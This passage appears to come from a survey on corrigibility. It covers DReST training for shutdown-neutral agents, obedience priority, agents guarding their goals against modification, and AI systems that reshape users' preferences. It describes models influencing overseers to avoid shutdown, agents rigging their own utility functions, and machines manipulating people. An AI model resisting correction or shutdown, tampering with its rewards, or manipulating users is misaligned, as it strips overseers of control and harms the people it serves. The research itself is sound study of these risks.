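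The machine might also manage the news, like the agent in the asteroid example, which likewise treated the probability of a press as fixed. If the machine treats a long run as likely and values each run length by what it would expect given that length, it still gains by building the arm that presses the button when the coin lands tails.

### Measuring neutrality and usefulness

To find out whether training produces such agents, researchers need to measure how evenly an agent chooses between lengths and how well it does within each one. Cullen and colleagues use two scores. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's distribution over lengths, which measures in bits how unpredictable its choice is:

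Neutrality = −Σₗ P(l)·log₂ P(l)

Here P(l) is the probability that the agent's run has length l. With two available lengths, Neutrality is 1 bit if the agent chooses each half the time, 0.47 if it chooses one nine times in ten, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. The score is separate from Neutrality+, which concerns lotteries.

Usefulness compares the value of the coins an agent collects, C, with the most that any agent could expect to collect in a run of the same length:

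Usefulness = Σₗ P(l) · E[C | l] / max E[C | l]

*Towards shutdownable agents*, a later write-up of the same project, illustrates the scores with a grid of squares. The agent's run ends after two steps unless it moves onto a button that delays shutdown by one step. At best, it can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run or a coin worth 4 in a long run. Four possible policies would score as follows.

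| Policy | Neutrality | Usefulness | Average value of coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always delay shutdown and take the 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Delay nine times in ten and take the best coin | 0.47 | 1 | 3.8 |
| Delay half the time and take the best coin | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Delay half the time, but miss half the coins in short runs | 1 | 0.75 | 2.5 |

The third policy is the target. It has the highest possible score on both measures, although it collects less than the first.

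### Training agents to choose at random

An ordinary reward for coins would teach an agent the first policy. Thornley and several collaborators therefore designed the Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent goes through the same grid many times in a row, and its reward for a coin depends on the lengths of its earlier runs in that series. In the i-th run, a coin of value c earns

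λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) · c/m,

where n is the number of earlier runs in the series with the same length as this one, k is the number of available lengths, m is the most the agent could collect at this length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

Dividing by m makes the best coin worth the same at every length, so a long run brings no extra reward. The power of λ reduces the reward for a length the agent has chosen too often. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths and the agent has just finished ten long runs in a row. The best coin would then be worth 0.9^(10 − 5) = 0.59 in another long run and 0.9^(0 − 5) = 1.69 in a short one. The agent can't deliberately alternate between lengths because every run looks the same to it. It does best by choosing a length at random and then collecting as much as it can.

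In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tested this reward on simple agents in grids and found that the agents learned to be both useful and neutral. The test used only tabular learning, in which an agent keeps a separate entry for each situation and so can't apply what it learns to a grid it has never seen.

Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks instead and tested them in new grids. They used two standard learning methods, PPO and A2C, and compared DReST with an ordinary reward for coins. Each series had 32 runs. They averaged the results over five training runs.

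| Learning method and reward | Usefulness in new grids | Neutrality in new grids |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C, ordinary | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.74 | 0.77 |

An agent that split its choices 79 to 21 in every grid would have a Neutrality of about 0.75, so these agents were far from an even split but also far from always choosing the same length. They were also more useful in new grids than the ordinary agents, which had done better in the training grids. Cullen and colleagues had not expected this, and suggest that choosing at random keeps an agent from fitting its training grids too closely. The DReST agents overtook the ordinary ones in new grids within 10 million of the 100 million training steps, even though they repeated each training grid 32 times and so saw fewer different ones.

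They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 written versions of the task. The model could press a delay button or not, and could take a larger coin, a smaller coin or nothing. In 1,000 new prompts with larger coin values, a model trained on the ordinary reward always pressed the button and took the larger coin. The DReST model did so 436 times and took the best coin available without the button 564 times. It never chose a worse coin for the length it had picked, so its Usefulness was 1. Its average Neutrality over five training runs was 0.97.

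These tests show only that the model had learned to choose between lengths at random. To test whether it would resist shutdown, Cullen and colleagues gave it 100 prompts with two options. One option had the higher expected reward but meant influencing a human overseer and weakening her control. The other had the higher reward at each length and left her in control. The ordinary model influenced the overseer 91% of the time and the DReST model 47%. That is a large drop, but a model that had only learned to pick at random would influence her about 50% of the time, and a model that satisfied Neutrality+ would never do so.

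The later write-up has a better test. The researchers trained two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 prompts, then tested them on 500 more in which the models could make a longer run more likely. Doing so raised their expected score but lowered the score they would get at any given length.

| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown, before and after DReST | Share of prompts where this was the likeliest choice, before and after |
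|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62, 0.30 | 0.594, 0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.42, 0.23 | 0.530, 0.000 |

Random choice can't explain these results, because it would have moved both averages towards 0.5. The training prompts contained no lotteries, so the models had extended what they learned to a new kind of choice, as Thornley's theory predicts. But they still gave probabilities of 0.30 and 0.23 to an option that Neutrality+ rules out. Llama also avoided influencing shutdown when doing so would have raised its score at every length, so it had apparently learned something broader than a refusal to give up score for influence. Qwen favoured influencing shutdown in those cases, as it should under the theory.

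All of these tasks were small, and the prompts included the length of each run. Cullen and colleagues plan to try more complex environments. They also want to test Thornley's hypothesis that it is easier to teach an agent to ignore the length of a run than to teach it to want what people want. The whole proposal relies on this hypothesis. Thornley expects it to hold because the condition is simple and trainers can easily observe how long a run lasts.

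Another open problem is that an agent may build other agents. In the online discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents*, a defender of the method concedes that it doesn't guarantee the new agents would be neutral, but argues that an agent would find it easiest to copy itself, and the copies would be neutral too. He adds that the agent wouldn't go to any trouble to hide what it was doing, so people would probably notice.

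### What neutral agents give up

Thorstad objects that these agents lose too much. In the grid with coins worth 2 and 4, the neutral agent collects 3 on average, compared with 4 for an agent that always delays shutdown. If the larger coin were worth 400, the averages would be 201 and 400. The neutral agent would have a perfect Usefulness score in both cases, because the score compares each run only with other runs of the same length.

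He likens the agent's reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes. Whether or not you go to jail, you will be better off if you have kept the money, so you shouldn't pay. The argument leaves out that paying makes jail less likely. The neutral agent likewise does its best at each length and ignores that it could make the better length more likely.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't measure usefulness in the ordinary sense. According to the later write-up, the expected value of the coins would be closer to that sense, but an agent could do well on that measure only by preferring longer runs, and such an agent might resist shutdown. They cite Thornley's argument that agents satisfying Neutrality+ can be useful in the ordinary sense, since they behave like expected utility maximisers that are certain they can't affect the length of their run. They haven't yet tested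 this.

Thorstad is right about the loss, and Thornley can't avoid it entirely, because the gains from a longer run are an ordinary agent's reason to resist shutdown. How much the loss matters depends on who controls the length of the run. If people decide when the coffee machine starts and stops, it can make as much coffee at six as any other machine. But if a flat battery also counts as the end of its run, it won't give up a minute of brewing to plug itself in. Designers could reduce the loss by counting only a press of the button as the end of a run, or by having someone else charge the machine. They still couldn't rely on the machine to extend its own run when an extra hour would be valuable.

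Thorstad thinks that whether this drawback is worth accepting depends on how likely ordinary agents are to resist shutdown when it matters, and that the case for worrying about such resistance is incomplete. Someone who expects agents to learn badly mistaken goals has more reason to accept the drawback.

### Putting obedience first

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, also give up completeness, but the gaps they consider are in the preferences of the person the machine serves. People who train language models often ask her which of two answers is better, without letting her say that she can't compare them. If she has to choose anyway, she may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. A machine that assumes her preferences are complete will treat this as a mistake, and so have less reason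 to defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the machine must allow for gaps in her preferences.

For shutdown, they drop a different axiom. Suppose the machine's utility is the sum of one number for its task and another for shutting down. Shutting down then has the same value whatever the machine's owner says, although she wants it to stop when she says "stop" and run when she says "run". So the machine should value following her instruction. But if obeying is worth 50 and a catering contract is worth 60, the machine will disobey to keep the contract. Whatever value the designer gives to obeying, some contract could be worth more.

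Benavoli and colleagues solve this by giving the instruction lexical priority. The machine first compares its options by whether they obey the instruction and considers its task only to break ties, so no amount of coffee can make up for disobeying. Utilities of this kind are called non-Archimedean, because one value is infinitely larger than another, and they violate the continuity axiom. Suppose the machine can obey and make ten cups, obey and make five, or disobey. Continuity requires some mixture of the first and third options to be exactly as good as the second. But a mixture with any chance of disobeying is worse than the second option, and one with no chance of disobeying is better.

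Earlier proposals to rank an agent's goals in strict order, with its task last, have the same structure. A strict order is simple to state, but it leads to extreme choices when the agent is unsure whether it will be able to obey. A coffee-making agent would give up all the coffee it could ever make to raise its chance of obeying by one in a billion, so a designer would have to specify how small a risk the agent may ignore.

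The priority must also cover attempts to influence the instruction. A machine that never receives the order to stop is as obedient as one that receives it and stops. If hiding the button doesn't count as disobedience, the machine will prefer to hide it, because it can then make more coffee.

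## How should an agent choose when it expects its preferences to change?

An agent with a goal usually has a reason to keep it, which is why designers work hard to make agents accept correction. Suppose a technician offers to convert a coffee machine into a tea machine. The machine would brew another 1,000 cups of coffee if left alone, but none after the conversion. It would then value tea as much as it now values coffee, but it decides using its present utility function, which counts only coffee, so it refuses.

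In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all sufficiently advanced systems would protect their utility functions from modification, a tendency the philosopher Nick Bostrom later called goal-content integrity. According to *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a page on Omohundro's website, a chess robot would resist a change that made it play checkers too, because it would then play less chess. The page also describes exceptions. A system that had become very poor might accept payment to adopt the goal of promoting someone's products, and a system defeated in war might accept new goals that kept some of its old ones if the alternative was destruction. Both would still be choosing by their present utility functions, because giving up part of a goal would be the best way left to achieve the rest.

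### Present or future utilities

Everitt, Filan and colleagues showed in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) that this argument depends on how an agent evaluates its future. In their example, a chess program finds a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always equals 1, the highest possible value. To put numbers on this, suppose the program gets utility 1 for each win and 0 for any other result, and each game counts nine tenths as much as the one before. If it wins half its games, its expected utility is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.81 + … = 5. After the replacement, it would have no reason to play well and would win one game in ten.

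| How the program evaluates its future | Keep the function | Replace it |
|---|---|---|
| By the utility function it will have then | 5 | 10 |
| By its present function, assuming it will play as it does now | 5 | 5 |
| By its present function, foreseeing how it will really play | 5 | 1 |

Everitt and colleagues call a program of the first kind hedonistic. It replaces its function, and in the worst case its only remaining goal is to survive to enjoy the result. An "ignorant" program uses its present function but does not account for how the change will affect its own later moves. It predicts no gain or loss from the change, so it may make the change, or damage itself, by accident. Only a "realistic" program, which predicts the careless play and judges it by its present function, has a reason not to change the function. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal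 policy, any policy it later adopts will do equally well by its original utility function in the situations it actually reaches.

The proof doesn't require a penalty for self-modification, so the agent can make its code faster. It assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, and it covers only changes to the utility function. A realistic chess program might still tamper with the chessboard software to make it report a win after every game.

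The same stability is a drawback if the original function is wrong, because a realistic agent resists correction. A realistic value learner whose utility function changes as it learns will also want to modify itself to stop learning. Dewey's value learner avoids this because it maximises a function, W, that stays the same whatever it learns.

### One party, three ways to plan

People can often predict that their preferences will change without being able to prevent it. This can lead to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) calls a dynamic choice problem, in which someone's choices together serve their concerns badly, even though each choice seems to serve those concerns well.

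Suppose a baker who starts work early is deciding in the afternoon whether to go to a party.

| Plan | Before eleven | After eleven | Next day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go, and leave at eleven | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Go, and stay until two | 3 | 6 | −10 | −1 |

She also has a present bias, meaning she gives extra weight to whatever is happening now. Say she halves the value of everything later. In the afternoon, the party and the next day are both in the future, so she halves all these numbers and their order stays the same. She prefers to go to the party and leave at eleven. But at eleven, staying on is worth the full 6, while the next day's tiredness is halved to 5, so she would rather stay. As Collins explains in *Sophisticated present bias*, the relative discount between two payoffs changes when one of them becomes due.

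The economist Robert Strotz analysed plans of this kind in 1955. Peter Hammond, also an economist, later contrasted naive with sophisticated choice, and in 1990 the philosopher Edward McClennen defended a third approach, resolute choice. A naive baker picks the plan she likes best and assumes she will carry it out. She goes to the party intending to leave at eleven, but stays until two and gets −1. A sophisticated baker works backwards from her prediction that she would stay until two. Going to the party would therefore give her −1 and staying at home 0, so she stays at home. A resolute baker goes to the party and gets 3, because she sticks to her plan to leave at eleven even though she would then rather stay.

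Strotz also considered precommitment. The sophisticated baker could arrange a lift with a friend who always leaves at eleven and lives too far away for her to walk home. In the afternoon, she should be willing to give up almost 3 for this arrangement.

McClennen argues for being resolute because the sophisticated baker does worse than she needs to by her own standards at both times. In the afternoon, she would rather go and leave at eleven than stay at home, and at eleven she would still rather have come and left than not have come. A resolute baker goes and leaves at eleven without needing a lift. But by then she has already enjoyed the first part of the party, and leaving is a mistake by her preferences at that moment. Under Gustafsson's principle of decision-tree separability, she should consider only what she can still get. Thornley's rule for agents with preferential gaps also lets past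 choices guide present ones, but unlike resolute choice, it never requires an agent to act against a preference.

Sophisticated choice therefore better predicts what an agent will do if it reconsiders at every step. An agent may or may not be capable of resolute choice. A designer could make a program resolute by having it follow whatever policy it chose at the start.

### Selves who disagree

The afternoon baker is easy to side with because the baker who wakes up tired the next morning will agree with her, but some changes of preference last. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's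 consent. He then asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

The nobleman plans like a sophisticated agent who has found a way to bind himself. But this doesn't settle whether his wife should keep her promise when, at fifty, he asks her to release him. Unlike someone giving in to a passing temptation, he may have thought about the question for years and now regard the document as a young man's folly. Parfit suggests that she may see the promise as one she made to the young man, which the older man cannot cancel.

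It is hard to accept that such disputes should be settled by counting the preferences of every period of a life equally. In an example from the philosopher Richard Brandt, a boy wants to celebrate his fiftieth birthday on a roller coaster. If he hates roller coasters by the time he is fifty, his childhood wish seems to give him no reason to go. Counting only present preferences does not settle the nobleman's case either, since it supports the young man when he signs and the older man when he asks for the land back.

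L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) adds that people may be unable to know what their later selves will be like. Some experiences teach a person something she couldn't have learned any other way, such as the taste of a fruit she has never tried. Others change what she cares about. Having a first child often does both. Paul argues that a prospective parent can't choose in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and asking how much she would value it, because she can't yet imagine what being a parent would be like for her. Paul suggests that she can instead ask whether she wants to discover what that life would be like and who she would become.

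One reply is that she can still assign probabilities to her future utilities. If reports from other parents suggest a 0.6 chance that she will value parenthood at 9 and a 0.4 chance that she will value it at 2, its expected value to her later self is 6.2. Paul objects that a decision based on other people's reports leaves out the chooser's own point of view, but such reports are surely some evidence. The reply deals less well with the change in what she cares about. Even if she knew that her later self would value parenthood at 9, she would still have to decide how much weight to give that value now.

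### Averaging over selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that an agent should maximise expected utility using a weighted average of its past, present and future utilities. Suppose a woman in a city can move to a remote farm (X) or stay (Y). X is worth 4 to her present self but would be worth 9 to her later self, because life on the farm would change her tastes. Y is worth 6 to both. If we leave out her past selves, the averages are as follows.

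| Weight of present self | Weight of later self | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 5.5 | 6 |

With equal weights she moves, and with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 she stays. Neither self's preferences determine the weights.

The selves' utilities also need a common scale and, because her choice affects which later self she becomes, a common zero point. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, adding 2 to every utility of the self she would become on the farm raises X from 5.5 to 6.1, and she would then move.

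The most serious objection is that the choice itself determines which later self exists. The self who values farm life at 9 will exist only if she moves, and if she stays, she will become someone who might value it at 1. Each option's score therefore depends partly on the preferences of the self it would create, so an option can score well by making her easy to please. Suppose she could also have herself hypnotised to enjoy sitting in a bare room. If this option is worth 0 to her present self and 20 to the hypnotised one, equal weights give it 10, more than either the farm or the city.

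Leaving hypnosis aside, she could have every self she might become score both options, then average the scores. If the farm self would value the city at 3, then X gets (4 + 9 + 1)/3 = 4.67 and Y gets (6 + 3 + 6)/3 = 5, so she stays. Her choice no longer determines which selves judge the options. But this method counts the preferences of a self who will never exist, and she has to decide which of her many possible selves to include.

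In a draft on corrigible AI, the philosopher Simon Goldstein reports that Pettigrew saw this danger and suggested giving less weight to selves whose values are further from one's present values. If the hypnotised self gets a weight of 0.1, hypnosis is worth 2 and she rejects it. But this remedy treats improvement and corruption alike. A man who grew up despising foreigners would give little weight to the more generous person he might become by living abroad. The remedy also doesn't settle the nobleman's case, because the young man and the landowner he may become each give little weight to the other.

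### Averaging as a way to correct machines

Goldstein proposes building machines that average over their present and future utility functions, so that they will let people give them new goals. Suppose a machine gets 1 unit of utility for each paperclip and has already made 500. If it keeps this goal, it will make another 500. If it lets people change the goal, it will make 500 staples instead. Its new utility function will give it 10 units for each staple and none for paperclips.

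| | Present function | Future function | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep making paperclips | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Switch to staples | 500 | 5,000 | 2,750 |

A machine that uses only its present utility function refuses the change, while one that averages its present and new functions accepts it. The machine must trust people to install the promised function, and they must "sweeten" that function by having it assign more utility to comparable work. If each staple were worth only 1, the average for switching would be 500 and the machine would refuse. With equal weights, a staple has to be worth more than 3 for the machine to switch.

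This gives the machine a reason to sweeten its own function, or to manipulate people into doing it. Goldstein's first remedy adapts Pettigrew's and gives less weight to sweeter functions. Let λ be the weight of the present function. The machine is indifferent about the change when

1,000 = 500λ + 5,000(1 − λ),

which makes λ about 0.89. If each staple were worth 100, λ would have to be about 0.99. With the weights set in this way, averaging does the same work as a compensating term, and it has to be just as exact.

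Goldstein's second remedy applies the average only to actions that take little effort, measured, for example, by computation used. The machine evaluates any other action with its present function alone. People could then control its goals by making a change easy when they want one and hard when they don't. Goldstein acknowledges that the machine might still influence people through many small, easy steps, and that the remedy fails if the machine can easily rewrite itself. He suggests combining the two remedies.

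Goldstein thinks averaging has the advantage of being more general than utility indifference, which he describes as a way to make a machine accept shutdown in particular. That comparison seems unfair, since Armstrong's version of indifference already covers a switch from any utility function to any other. One useful difference is that averaging without the special weights can make a machine want a correction that people offer, whereas a compensated machine merely doesn't mind it.

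### When the old utilities no longer apply

The methods so far assume that an agent can apply its old utility function to its new situation. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers what happens when it can't. De Blanc calls the agent's model of its environment its ontology. A programmer might define a utility function in terms of the things in that model, and the agent might later replace the model with a better one. In his example, an agent that knows only classical physics has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its goal defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The agent still wants the same thing, but it can no longer use its utility function to evaluate outcomes. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

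A designer could avoid the problem by defining utility over the agent's perceptions, which stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this because people care about the world outside the agent, and a reward signal is only a stand-in for that world. The agent may also try to manipulate the signal.

He proposes translating the old function instead. For each state in the new model, the agent assigns a probability to each state in the old model that might correspond to it. This gives a map, φ, from new states to old ones. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it might correspond to.

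To find φ, the agent looks for translations in both directions that preserve as much of the two models' structure as possible. If it translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same prediction the new model gives directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about what the agent will perceive. De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how far one probability distribution is from another, and chooses the translations that minimize the total.

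He tested this on an agent that believes its corridor has four positions. The agent can move left or right, it can see whether it is at either end, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten searches, the program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second position with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle position almost evenly between the old second and third. The right-hand end therefore keeps utility 1 and all the other positions get 0, as one would hope. If the old positions had had utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new ones would have 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3.

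De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and takes too much computation for large ones. It also relies entirely on how the two models predict events, but two ways of dividing up the world can predict events equally well and still differ in what someone would care about. He adds that people face such crises too, for example when they have to reinterpret their values in a new picture of the world, and that it would help to know how they do it.

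In practice, the programmer might give the agent many possible models and translate the utility function into all of them before switching the agent on. Adopting a new model would then be ordinary learning, but the agent couldn't question the translation rule, just as a value learner can't question its rule about evidence.

### When a system shapes the preferences it serves

A machine can also change the preferences of the people it is meant to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* describes a woman who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, but later tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant is in the same position as the nobleman's wife, except that it can also influence what its owner wants. If its designers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may do best by soothing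 her worries about her health until she is content to eat badly, which is rigging applied to a person's preferences instead of a reward function.

The paper models such cases by giving a person a separate reward function for each possible state of mind. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. He dislikes the first one, which scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one scores 100. A system that adds up his reactions as they occur will therefore show him conspiracy theories whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

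The paper compares eight answers to the question of whose preferences should judge what the system does.

| Notion | Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | The system gains by making her easier to please |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Those she has at the start | The system may stop her from changing her mind |
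| Natural shifts | Those she would have had at each moment without the system | The system can't help her improve on them, and may still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at each moment, provided the system leaves their development unchanged | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | Those she has now, for the next step only | The system is less capable and may still influence her |
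| Privileged reward | One set that someone has picked as correct | Someone has to pick it |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | Often only inaction qualifies |

Initial reward resembles the goal preservation that Omohundro described, but it can lead a system to change the preferences it serves. In an example adapted from Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he will hate it once he becomes one. A system that serves his initial preferences encourages him to become a poet and then keeps him at it, however miserable he is.

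ParetoUD, the paper's own proposal, is the most cautious. A policy qualifies only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the qualifying policies, the system chooses one that no other improves on under one reward function without doing worse under another. This resembles letting every possible self judge each option, except that any single self can veto it. In Bob's case, only doing nothing qualifies.

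Shortening the system's planning horizon doesn't reliably help. A short horizon rules out slow kinds of influence and can make other kinds not worth their initial loss, as with Bob. But it also makes the system ignore long-term harm. A system that considers only the next click will recommend clickbait, while one that plans further ahead can learn that clickbait makes people lose trust in its recommendations.

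The numbers alone also don't show whether an influence is acceptable. If the same numbers described a boy who hates his first piano lesson and loves all the later ones, many people would think the teacher was right to insist. The paper concludes that designers must either limit a system to changes that every possible self would accept, or make difficult judgements about which influences are legitimate. It expresses cautious optimism that designers can find acceptable compromises, since people manage to help one another without a general theory of whose preferences count.

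Designers also have to distinguish a change of preference from noise. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. They analysed the answers of 404 participants who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which appeared in every session. On average, participants changed their answers to the repeated comparisons about 6–20% of the time, and more often when the trade-offs were harder. Models trained on the answers of the least stable participants had error rates 5–16% higher than models for the most stable ones.

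Some participants seemed to simplify their reasoning over time by considering fewer facts about the patients. Others' choices appeared to vary at random, perhaps because they were tired or inattentive. Keswani and colleagues argue that a system should follow a person who has adopted new values but ignore arbitrary variation, and that it is hard to tell from choices alone which has happened. In the preprint *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences*, Pramanik (2026) claims that choice data can reveal a different distinction, between past choices that alter later preferences and those that are only evidence of them.

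In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in real situations. They regard influence on people's preferences as natural and unavoidable, partly because even asking people what they want can shape their answers. They think a system should try to improve a person's well-being over time, within limits on how it may change her. For example, it must not create too much conflict between her immediate wants and her deeper values, or leave her too dissatisfied with what happened, judged by the preferences she ends up with.

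The second limit has the same weakness as final reward. Bob will be satisfied with having become a conspiracy theorist, so a system could meet the limit by converting him thoroughly enough. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation and on distorting people's beliefs, and these would have to rule out Bob's conversion but allow the piano lessons.
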